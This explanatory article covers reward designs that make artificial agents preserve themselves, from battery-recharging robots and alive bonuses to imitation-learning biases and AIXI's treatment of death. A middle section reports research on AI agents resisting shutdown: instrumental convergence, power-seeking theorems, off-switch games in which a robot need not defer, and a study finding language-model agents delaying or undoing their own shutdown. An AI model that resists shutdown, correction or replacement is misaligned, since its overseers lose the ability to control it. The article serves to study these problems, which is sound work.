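# Homeostatic and survival-based rewards as engineered self-preservation in artificial agents

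## What it means to reward an agent for surviving

Engineered self-preservation means deliberately designing an artificial agent to keep itself running. The agent may be a robot, a simulated animal, a game character or a program built on a language model. Its designers may reward it for staying on, for keeping internal quantities such as energy or temperature within limits, or for avoiding damage. They may also run many agents and keep the ones that last. Some agents protect themselves without being designed to, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in distinguishing these agents from those designed to protect themselves.

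The designer of a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office could reward it for each can, for its battery's charge level, or for each minute it stays on. Under any of these schemes, the robot will sooner or later drive to its charging dock, so someone who saw only that trip could not tell which scheme was in use. Watching what the robot does after charging would help, because a robot rewarded for cans goes back to collecting them, while one rewarded for charge or time has no reason to leave the dock.

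### Reward, return and the end of reward

The can-collecting robot is a stock example in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, uses it to introduce the basic terms. The agent is the part that makes decisions, and everything else is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state (here, only whether the battery is high or low) and chooses to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. One step later it receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning changes the policy so that it earns more reward. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment, even inside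 the robot's casing. This includes the battery, so a designer can make the reward depend on its charge, as on any other fact about the world.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A steady reward of 1 per step has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games of chess, and each episode ends at a terminal state. Sutton and Barto treat termination as entering a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. Designers usually model both death and switch-off this way.

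A reward based only on collecting cans can still lead a robot to protect its battery. Suppose a charged robot finds one can per step and γ is 0.9, so that its future reward is worth 10 (ignoring later trips to the dock). The battery is now low. One more search has an even chance of yielding a can or running the battery flat, which ends the episode. Recharging takes one step without a can, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Searching once more and then recharging is worth ½ × (1 + 0.9 × 9) = 4.55, so the robot recharges. If γ is 0, searching is worth ½ and recharging is worth 0, so the robot searches despite the risk of running flat.

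In this example, charge has only instrumental value, because it is worth having only as a way to get cans. Cans have terminal value, meaning that the reward function assigns reward to them directly, whatever else they lead to. (The word has nothing to do with terminal states.) The textbook's own robot is a slightly mixed case, because the designer also penalizes a flat battery directly, in addition to the lost cans. When the battery runs flat, someone rescues the robot and restores it to full charge, and the robot receives a reward of −3. Without that penalty, a rescue would be as good as a trip to the dock, and the robot would do best never to drive there.

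This suggests testing any design by holding all other sources of reward equal and checking whether the agent still gets more reward for continuing to operate. If the office will never contain another can, a robot rewarded only for each can gets zero whether it is on or off, but a robot rewarded for each minute it stays on still loses reward by stopping.

Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding an agent for the means to a goal rather than the goal itself. They point out that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them and still lose the game. A designer who rewards a robot for keeping its battery charged, hoping it will collect more cans, makes the same mistake and gets a robot that stays at its dock. The warning does not apply when survival is the designer's goal.

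### Homeostasis, from physiology to a machine

The idea of rewarding internal balance comes from physiology. Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929 (Bechtel and Bich, 2024, *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*). He built it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the conditions he had in mind vary. Human body temperature normally ranges from 36.3 to 37.3°C over a day, and blood glucose normally lies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. When glucose rises above that range, the body moves the excess into connective tissue and stores some of it as glycogen in the liver and muscles, which it converts back into glucose if the level falls too low. Serious symptoms begin only when glucose drops to around 45, and above 180 it spills into the kidney.

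The cyberneticists of the 1940s, who studied control in animals and machines together, narrowed this picture to the thermostat, a mechanism that compares a variable with a set point, its target value, and acts to shrink the difference. A reward based on the thermostat penalizes the agent for every departure from the set point, whereas one based on Cannon's picture might impose no penalty across a comfortable range and a large one near the viability boundary, the limit beyond which the agent dies. Bechtel and Bich also argue that Cannon cared about constancy because it lets the organism carry on the activities that keep it alive, not as a goal in itself. Rewarding an agent for balance reverses that order, since balance becomes the goal and staying alive may be only a way to keep collecting the reward.

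W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, finished building a homeostatic machine, the homeostat, in March 1948. It consisted of four interconnected Royal Air Force bomb-control units, each with a magnet on top that could swing away from its central position. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits for a system to survive, and in the homeostat these were the angles of the magnets. The editorial introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* describes two levels of operation. While the essential variables stayed in range, the connections between the units did not change. When a change in conditions pushed a variable out of range, a higher level reset the connections at random, which the introduction compares to mutation in evolution. A setting that brought the variables back into range remained because nothing triggered another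 reset.

This search uses no reward and no foresight, since it begins only once a variable has left its range. Random search also quickly becomes impractical as parts are added, because ten parts with ten settings each have ten billion combinations. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) gives this as the reason the original homeostats could not scale up. He restates their objective as maximising the probability of surviving over many steps, which reinforcement learning can pursue.

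### Four ways survival can enter a design

The simplest survival reward is a fixed amount for each step the agent survives. In the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent can receive +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen. Alternatively, it can receive 0 until the pole falls and −1 when it does, with discounting to make a later fall count less than an early one. Either way, the agent does best by putting off failure as long as possible.

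A designer can instead penalize deviations in the agent's internal state. The reward usually depends on the drive, a number that measures how far that state is from its set points, or on changes in the drive. The reward the agent receives by staying alive then depends on how well it can keep its internal variables near their set points, and on the reward the designer assigns after death.

Survival can also determine which agents are kept. The designer, or a simulated environment, discards agents that fail and copies or varies the ones that last. These agents may have no reward for survival, or no reward at all, like a setting of the homeostat. The test therefore has to be applied separately to the agent's own reward function, if it has one, and to the fitness score that determines which agents remain, and the results can differ.

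Finally, survival may matter only because reward stops when the agent does, as when a flat battery ends the episode for the robot rewarded for each can it collects. The agent gets no reward for staying on, so whether it gains by continuing depends entirely on the other rewards it would receive. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero, and which heads for shutdown as soon as it can. For the same reason, a penalty on deviation can undermine self-preservation, because an agent penalized for hunger at every step until it dies may do best by dying. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the general result for agents with consistent preferences that care about outcomes and not about the off button itself. If such an agent's actions can determine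 whether someone presses the button, it prevents the press if it prefers what follows without it, and causes the press if it prefers what follows with it.

### Self-preservation that nobody designed

Most writing on machines that resist shutdown concerns agents for which survival matters only because shutdown ends their reward. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves "unless explicitly counteracted". (His "drives" are tendencies in behaviour, unrelated to the drive in homeostatic rewards.) His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by its own standards. Self-protection is thus an instrumental value that many different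 goals share. The claim that such shared values exist is called instrumental convergence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, so that only where an agent ends up matters. If an agent can settle for good in any of three states, one of them shutdown, and each carries a different reward, shutdown is best in only a third of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. In general, they proved that when an agent has other states to settle in, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. With two or more alternatives, avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions in this sense. Their example is Pac-Man, where the agent could settle in the "game over" screen or in thousands of other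 states. The proof covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, though they expect its main conclusions to apply more widely.

Researchers dispute how much the theorem predicts about real agents. It allows shutdown to have any reward, but a designer who follows the textbook convention sets that reward at zero, which makes the signs of the other rewards matter a great deal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would favour going there. Either the danger is very easy to remove, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. The second seems more plausible.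 This objection does not affect Omohundro's chess robot argument, which starts from a known goal and needs no counting.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would let a human switch it off. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but does not know U. Suppose U is +10 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 5 if the human is rational, because the human will stop the action only if it is harmful. If the robot is instead certain that U is 2, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the human would switch it off by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 1.8. More generally, they proved that a robot certain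 of its objective does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational. They do not consider it always wrong to bypass the human, and give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler.

In later versions of the off-switch game, it is harder to get the robot to defer to the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the assistant may not defer even when the human is perfectly rational. In one example, the assistant knows which versions of an operating system some file-deleting code will run on, but only the human knows which version the computer has. The best joint plan can then have the assistant act without asking in some cases.

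Designed and undesigned self-preservation can look identical from the outside. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, therefore define self-preservation as anything an agent does, for any reason, to stop, put off or undo its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They observed it in 26.4% of their test episodes with language-model agents. Engineered self-preservation differs in that a designer put it there, and this affects what can remove it. A robot rewarded for each can it collects has no reason to protect itself once the last can is in the bin, but a robot rewarded for each minute it stays on still does. The remedy from the off-switch game does not work on the second robot, because it already knows what another minute is worth and learns nothing about that from a human's decision to switch it off. It treats the human as just another part of the environment, and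 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot never does better by waiting for the human to decide.

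## Robots that recharge themselves

The first robots meant to recharge their own batteries had no reward function and did not learn. W. Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built two at home with Vivian Walter's help and showed them to the press in December 1949. He called the robots tortoises, named the first two Elmer and Elsie, and had six more made in early 1951. Each had three wheels, a drive motor, a steering motor, and a photocell that turned with the front wheel so it always pointed where the tortoise was heading.

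### How a weak battery was meant to bring the tortoise home

*The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) explains the circuit using Walter's surviving operating notes. The photocell fed two vacuum tubes in a row. Each tube amplified the signal and worked a relay, an electrical switch that controlled the motors.

In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the driving motor at half speed, so the tortoise looped slowly across the floor while its photocell swept the room. A moderate light gave a weak signal, which triggered the second relay only after both tubes had amplified it. That relay stopped the steering motor and put the driving motor on full power, so the tortoise headed for the light. If it drifted off course, it lost the light and scanned again until it had a better heading. Close to a bright lamp, the signal was strong enough after one tube to open the first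 relay, which restarted the steering motor at half speed and made the tortoise veer away.

The tortoise's return to its hutch depended on its response to bright light. A bright lamp repelled a freshly charged tortoise, but as the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less and the tortoise would run right up to the lamp. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger in the hutch. The charger held the tortoise still until its battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again and it left. The battery affected the tortoise's behaviour only because it also powered the amplifier. No part of the machine measured its charge or chose between charging and exploring.

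This probably never worked from start to finish. Holland found no record of a complete cycle, and Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". A 1950 BBC newsreel shows Elsie running straight to her hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and Walter never fitted a charger to the replacement. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have shown the low-battery effect. It also quotes a 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher with a different explanation of the effect, that a weak battery could no longer turn the steering motor, so the tortoise could not veer away. The photographs show Elsie entering a lighted hutch, but they don't show that a low battery caused her to go there.

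### Docks and thresholds

In the 1960s the Johns Hopkins Beast, a robot controlled by transistor circuits rather than a computer, wandered the white corridors of a laboratory looking for black wall outlets and plugged itself in when it found one. Later researchers put much effort into making the connection reliable. *Towards Socially Constrained Power Management for Long-Term Operation of Mobile Robots*, by Deshmukh, Vargas and colleagues, describes a docking station from "Staying alive", a 2002 paper by Silverman and colleagues. The station tolerated large errors in the robot's angle and position, and a Pioneer 2DX research robot found it using a camera and laser beacons. In "Staying alive longer" (2003), the team added a circuit that shut down all the robot's systems once it docked, so that the battery charged faster and filled completely.

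Silverman's robot went to charge when its battery fell below a fixed level, which was the standard method at the time. Despite the titles, it gained nothing by staying on, whereas an agent rewarded for each minute of operation would lose reward every time that circuit shut it down.

The timing of charging matters because charging takes so long. Deshmukh and colleagues report that a later Pioneer model needs three to four hours of charging for three to four hours of use, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner needs three hours of charging for two hours of use. Some researchers tried other rules for when to charge. Austin and colleagues (2001) sent their robot to charge after a fixed time, which is easier to measure than the battery's charge. Sempé and colleagues (2002) had several robots share a station without communicating, and each charged whenever it came across the station free, even if its battery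 was nearly full. This worked because the robots could run for eight times as long as they charged, but visiting a charger with a nearly full battery can waste a lot of time.

### Work, find fuel, refuel

In 1997 the ethologist David McFarland and his colleague Emmet Spier proposed a way to describe the routine of a robot that recharges itself, which Wawerla summarises in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (2010). They plot the robot's charge against the money it has earned for its owner. In the "basic cycle", the robot works, which raises money and lowers charge, then searches for fuel, which lowers charge and earns nothing, and then refuels, which raises charge and lowers money if the robot has to pay for electricity. The robot need not end each cycle with the same amount of money, since it may make a profit, but it cannot keep going indefinitely if its charge falls from one cycle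 to the next. Wawerla points out that the cycle omits the trip from the charger back to work, which also takes time and energy.

McFarland and Spier's robot chose between working and refuelling by multiplying its deficit in each resource by a "cue", the strength of the sensor signal that the resource was nearby. It then pursued the resource with the larger product. A robot that could not see a charger had an energy cue of zero, so it would never look for one, however empty its battery. Spier fixed this with a small permanent cue, in effect an assumption that there was a charger somewhere. In Spier's simulations, only one of four simpler rules ever beat this method, and only in one kind of environment. That rule took the resource that was easiest to get, or the closest one if the easiest was out of view. Wawerla reads the same graphs as showing that it did about as well overall as the cue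 method.

McFarland also worked with Luc Steels in Brussels on an arena where robots worked for their energy. A fixed supply of power fed both a charging station and a set of boxes with lamps on top. A robot could bump into a box to reduce the power the box drew for a while, which left more for the charger. In a later simulated version, Steels had the robot learn which behaviour to use when. It tried random links between sensors and behaviours, and kept a link if the midpoint between its highest and lowest battery levels rose during the trial. Energy itself was the learning signal, as in a homeostatic reward. Andreas Birk objected that this signal was too slow to save a robot about to run flat. He added a faster one that treated any rise in power consumption as bad, because a robot pushing against a wall draws more current and a docked robot draws less from its battery. Birk gave no performance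 figures.

In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) turned competing needs into rewards that standard reinforcement learning methods could use. Their framework represents each of the robot's goals as a drive and keeps the drives on comparable scales, so that none dominates merely because of its units. Each drive's priority can also change over the robot's lifetime. A robot in a building with few chargers could therefore come to give energy more weight than the same robot in a building full of them, though energy has terminal value for the robot in both cases.

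### When to leave for the dock

Jens Wawerla and Richard Vaughan took the opposite approach in 2007. Their robot had to visit a list of sites in order as quickly as possible, and energy mattered only because running out would delay it. The robot could detour to a charging station, or stop anywhere on its route and charge slowly from solar cells. Wawerla and Vaughan borrowed a rule from foraging theory, which predicts that animals choose food to maximise their net energy gain per unit of time. Before each leg, the robot calculated this rate for a detour to the charger now and for a detour on each later leg it could reach on its present charge. It went to the charger immediately if that gave the best of these rates and a higher rate than the solar cells.

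Wawerla's thesis reports 83,300 simulated trials. Each had 20 sites, few enough to find the best possible schedule by checking every option. The foraging rule took 0.6% longer than the best schedule on average. A threshold that adapted to the distance of the next site and the charger took 12.8% longer, and a fixed threshold took 47.5% longer. The fixed threshold did badly because it had to be high enough for the site farthest from the charger, so the robot recharged far too often everywhere else. When the robot's estimates of what travel required were off by random amounts, the foraging rule still took only 1.6% longer than the best schedule on average.

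### Four ways to handle energy

To see how the choice of rule or reward affects a robot, suppose it has a 100-unit battery and earns 1 for each step of work. The dock is 10 steps from the work site. Each step away from the dock uses 1 unit, and each step at the dock restores 10. Starting full, the robot drives out for 10 steps, works for 80, drives back on its last 10 units and charges for 10 steps. It earns 80 in 110 steps, or 0.73 per step. It should leave work with exactly 10 units, because leaving with 30 earns 60 in 88 steps, or 0.68 per step, and leaving with 9 strands it one step short of the dock.

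The designer writes a fixed recharging threshold into the program. A threshold of 30 allows for mishaps and reduces the robot's earnings by about 6%. But if the work moves to a site 40 steps from the dock, a robot with the same threshold runs out of charge on the way back.

A hard constraint instead forbids any step that would leave too little charge for the trip back. It adjusts to the distance home if the robot knows that distance, and no reward for work, however large, can override it. Without such a constraint, an agent that maximises its return may choose to let its battery run out. With 10 units left, the example robot can work for 10 more steps and stop for good, or go home, recharge and carry on indefinitely. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 9.6 for working on and 61 for going home. At 0.95, it is 8.0 for working on and only 4.2 for going home, because going home means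 30 steps without reward, and discounting over that delay shrinks all later rewards.

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, derived the general condition for this and tested it on a simulated robot whose work lost value with every second of delay. If the value fell by more than about 0.2% per second, the robot earned most by working until its battery died. They suggest this could be sensible in rescue missions, and describe the robot and its owner as "indifferent to the lifespan of the robot". They also found that a partial charge is sometimes better than a full one. When the value of work fell by 0.03% per second, their model had the robot leave the dock after 1,219 seconds, with its battery about a quarter full.

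A designer who wants the robot to return to its dock can add a penalty for an empty battery. In the example with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 10 for running flat cuts the value of continuing to work from 8.0 to 1.7, which makes returning the better choice. How large the penalty must be depends on the discount factor, the distance to the dock and the reward for work. A large enough reward for work can still outweigh the penalty, but it could not override a constraint.

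Finally, the designer might reward the robot for each unit it charges. At 1 per unit, charging earns 10 per step until the battery is full, while work earns 1 per step. Suppose the robot can burn 5 units per step by spinning its wheels beside the dock. It can then drain the battery in 20 steps and refill it in 10, earning 100 in 30 steps, or 3.3 per step. Going out to work and charging as before earns 180 in 110 steps, or 1.6 per step. The robot therefore does best to stop working and repeatedly drain and refill its battery. In this example, any reward above 0.3 per unit has that effect. The designer could remove this incentive by subtracting the same amount for every unit the robot uses, so that draining and refilling earns nothing apart from the effect of discounting. Rewards based on a fall in drive rely on the same cancellation.

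### Energy as a scheduling problem

Software for working robots mostly handles recharging as a scheduling problem. Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates robot fleets, estimates how much charge a robot will have left after each task. According to the developers' thread *How does the automatic go to battery task work?*, it inserts a trip to the charger before any task that would take the battery below a threshold, and rejects that order of tasks if even a recharge would not be enough. It also sends a robot back to its charger when the battery comes within a safety margin of the threshold. In *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks*, alex-roba complained that this margin seems to work only when the robot is idle, so a robot on a long job far from its charger can drain its battery to a critical level. A developer replied that the current version could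 not feasibly interrupt a task for charging, since robots are often carrying something at the time.

In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech introduced the Walker S2, a factory humanoid that removes a spent battery from its own back and fits a fresh one, so that it can work around the clock. A company could use rewards to train the skilled arm movements this takes, but the decision to swap needs no reward for energy, because a rule based on the remaining charge is enough. Rewards for energy are more common in research robots, such as the Cyber Rodents, which learned to capture battery packs.

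### A blocked dock and an off switch

When a tortoise bumped into something blocking the way to the hutch, its shell closed a contact that turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The tortoise then butted and turned about once a second, without responding to light, until it got clear or its battery died. A robot with a fixed threshold keeps trying to dock or stops and reports a fault, depending on its program. Under a hard constraint, the robot may have no permitted action left, and it then needs a backup rule. A penalty for running flat gives the robot a reason to clear the path or look for another charger. If it can do neither, it will incur the penalty whatever it does, so it might as well keep working. A robot rewarded for each unit of charge has the most to lose from a blocked dock, because the dock is its main source of reward.

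These designs differ more sharply in whether the robot gains by avoiding being switched off. Once the work runs out, the robots with a threshold or a constraint gain nothing by staying on, like the can-collecting robot in an office with no cans left. The robot with a penalty may do better if it is switched off, provided that being switched off with some charge left avoids the penalty. In the example, if it knew that someone would switch it off on its last unit of charge, it would do best to work for nine more steps until then, which is worth 7.4, rather than go home, which is worth 4.2. Only the robot rewarded for each unit it charges still gains by staying on after the work runs out, because it can keep draining and refilling its battery.

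Even that robot would resist only if it could connect the switch with the loss of its reward, and most of these machines cannot. Wawerla and Vaughan's model has four states: refuelling, driving to work, working and driving back. The robot stops only if it runs out of energy away from the charger. The model includes no people and no off switch, so the robot's calculations could not favour protecting the switch. The tortoise had a power lever on its back, but its circuit could not detect a hand reaching for the lever. The fact that these robots do not resist being switched off is therefore weak evidence about what a robot with the same reward and a fuller model of its surroundings would do.

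A robot can also undo a person's action without representing the person. According to a manual for Pioneer research robots hosted by ManualsOnline, a user can press a button to stop charging and retract the charging mechanism, but the robot's control software "may act to reverse your actions" by restarting the motors, driving back to the dock and charging again. The software responds to the loss of charging power, and could do the same if the plug had come loose.

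## Bonuses for staying alive and the sign of the reward

A designer who wants an agent to last can ignore batteries and docks and give it an alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step before it dies or falls. If the bonus is c and the agent lasts T steps, it contributes

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. (Multiply the sum by γ, subtract the result from the original sum, and every term cancels except c − γᵀc.) With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, lasting 30 steps adds about 26, lasting 100 steps adds about 63, and lasting for ever adds 100. The constant can also be negative, and designers often use a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry.

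### Adding a constant when the agent can end the episode

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the best. If the agent can end the episode, the amount added depends on the episode's length, which the agent partly controls. A positive c then favours policies that prolong the episode, and a negative c favours policies that end it sooner.

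Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent stands 30 steps from a goal worth 20. Reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can also stand still for as long as it likes, or step off a ledge and die at once, which gives a return of zero. With no bonus, the walk is worth 20 × 0.99³⁰, or about 14.8. A constant of 1 per step adds or subtracts about 26 over the walk:

| Constant per step | Walk to the goal | Stand still for ever | Die at once | Best choice |
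|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 0 | 0 | Walk |
| −1 | −11.2 | −100 | 0 | Die |
| +1 | 40.8 | 100 | 0 | Stand still |

The goal and the route to it are the same in every row. When the designer subtracts 1 per step to get a faster walk, the agent jumps off the ledge. It never finishes if the designer instead adds 1 per step to keep it safe.

In this example, any bonus above 0.2 per step stops the agent from finishing, however close the goal is. Even right next to the goal, the agent must choose between collecting 20 and collecting c per step forever, which is worth 100c. Distance matters when the constant is negative. At −1 per step, the agent walks to a goal up to 18 steps away and chooses to die if the goal is farther. Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.9 makes a bonus of 1 per step worth at most 10, so the agent walks to the goal.

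A designer could cancel these effects by letting the agent keep receiving c after the episode ends, or by giving it the equivalent lump sum of c/(1 − γ) at the end. With c = +1, the walk is then worth 114.8, while standing still and dying are each worth 100, so the agent walks. But the bonus no longer encourages the agent to stay alive, because it did so only by stopping at death.

### The healthy reward in walking simulations

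Researchers often compare learning algorithms on three simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Humanoid, and the four-legged Ant. In the standard versions, the agent gains reward for moving forward, loses some for the force it uses, and receives a fixed "healthy reward" for every time step its body stays within set limits, such as a minimum torso height. By default, the episode ends when the body leaves those limits.

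No goal ends the episode here, so the bonus cannot keep the agent from finishing, but it can make the agent cautious. Suppose the healthy reward is 1 per step, running earns another 2, and γ is 0.99. Standing still without ever falling has a discounted return of 100. Running has a higher return only if the risk of a fall is below about 2% per step. Without the healthy reward, standing still would earn nothing and the agent would run whatever the risk.

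These episodes can also end because time runs out, commonly after 1,000 steps, and many learning algorithms treat this differently from a fall. After a fall, the algorithm sets the agent's future reward to zero. When time runs out, it uses its own estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to receive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice and follows it. An agent trained this way learns to avoid falling but has no reason to avoid the end of the session, even though both stop it from acting. How the training software records a switch-off therefore partly determines whether an alive bonus gives the agent a reason to resist it.

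### Survival bias in imitation learning

An agent can also receive an alive bonus that no designer added. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a designer's reward. One widely used method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to take steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

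The problem comes from the formula that turns D into a reward, commonly −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that this formula rewards the agent for almost any step, while the end of the episode gives zero by default. The agent may then move in loops, or take tiny steps near the expert's path, and never complete the demonstrated task.

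In their example, the expert goes from the start to a midpoint and then to the goal. The agent goes to the midpoint, returns to the start, and then follows the expert's route. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps, so a perfect discriminator gives it a D of ½ and a reward of about 0.30. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is ⅔ and its reward is about 0.48. The step back earns nothing because the expert never took it. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the route with the loop. The loop would yield less only if the reward for the first step were below about 0.01.

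The alternative formula, log D, is never positive, so each extra step lowers the agent's total reward. The agent therefore ends the episode as soon as it can, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls termination bias. Even a formula that allows both signs can cause this bias early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that such agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

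These biases also make good results hard to interpret. If the task is to stay upright, an agent whose rewards are always positive may succeed regardless of what the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a reward formula with the right sign for the task can produce good results even without expert recordings.

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues stop assuming that the end of an episode is worth zero. They add an absorbing state, a terminal state that leads only to itself, and mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognise it and score it like any other state. If the expert's recordings usually end at the goal, the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and earns reward. If the expert keeps going while the agent keeps falling over, it looks like the agent's behaviour and earns little. In principle, the agent could receive the absorbing state's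 whole value, γr/(1 − γ) for a reward of r per step, all at once, but they found training much less stable that way.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that a single absorbing state does not distinguish between the several ways an episode may end, only some of which complete the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that adding an absorbing state also takes extra engineering, because someone must modify each environment to include it, and that it turns a task of limited length into an endless one.

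### An offset of one in a walking model

Milosevic and colleagues worked out the effect of adding a constant to the reward when an agent loses reward gradually instead of dying suddenly. In their method, stochastic decision horizons, the designer sets limits on the agent's behaviour, and the software computes a continuation probability, α, from how far each step exceeds them. It then multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α. For a simulated walker with a limit of 80 newton-metres on the torque at the knee's end stop, a torque of 120 gives an α of about 0.90, which reduces the reward for that step and all later rewards by about a tenth.

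The agent keeps walking after such a step, but the effect is mathematically the same as a 10% chance of dying. The survival probability is the chance that this imaginary process is still running at a randomly chosen moment, where earlier moments are more likely to be chosen. Milosevic and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the reward changes the agent's objective (its return multiplied by 1 − γ) by exactly that constant times the survival probability.

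Their walking models learn to use as little muscular effort as possible, and the reward for each step is 1 minus effort. By the theorem, the 1 is an alive bonus, though it also keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and an agent could gain by breaking the limits, because that would shrink all its later penalties.

To see how strong the bonus was, they trained one version of a 22-muscle walker with the usual reward and another to maximise survival alone. Averaged over three training runs each, the survival probability was 0.691 (± 0.007) with the usual reward and 0.683 (± 0.014) with survival alone, so training only for survival did not improve it. The survival-only agent also exceeded the limits by more on an average step (0.111 against 0.082).

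Milosevic and colleagues conclude that the bonus of 1 already creates substantial pressure to survive, but they don't claim that either walker reached the highest survival possible. The comparison supports their conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, which would require a third walker rewarded only with the negative of its effort. "Survival" here means staying within the limits of a normal gait, not staying upright. By the ordinary measure, both walkers did well, averaging 922 and 935 steps out of a possible 1,000.

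### Death for an ideal agent

The same dependence on sign appears in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what very capable agents might do.

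AIXI's definition allows for death almost by accident. Some of the programs it considers may never produce another observation, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. For example, if AIXI assigns a probability of 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other one, 0.1 is missing.

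Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no further observation can take no further action, which is a reasonable definition of death for a program. They proved that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if, with that probability, it would enter a permanent death state with a reward of zero, although AIXI's definition does not set that value.

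The reward for death stays at zero even if the designer shifts all the other rewards. Martin and colleagues considered a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it never takes an action that means certain death, provided that some other action is worth more than zero. If the designer subtracts enough from every reward to make them all negative, the same agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. The ledge example works the same way, except that the designer of a walking task can see where the episode ends and set a reward for it. If some rewards are positive and others negative, neither theorem applies, and the agent prefers certain death only when the highest total reward it can expect from living is less than zero.

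Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of making itself more capable. Unlike other tripwires, this one has no explicit condition that a clever agent could evade. They concede that a suicidal agent is dangerous and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard. An agent that loses reward on every step also has a reason to die as quickly as possible, whatever damage that does to its surroundings.

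Martin and colleagues also proved that when AIXI has to learn about its environment, its estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the course of action it takes, however dangerous that course is. Suppose it starts by considering it equally likely that it is in a safe world or in a risky one that is identical except for a 10% chance of dying on every step. Each step it survives is slight evidence for the safe world, and it can learn nothing from its own death, the only event that would favour the risky one. After 10 steps it gives the risky world a probability of about 26%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%.

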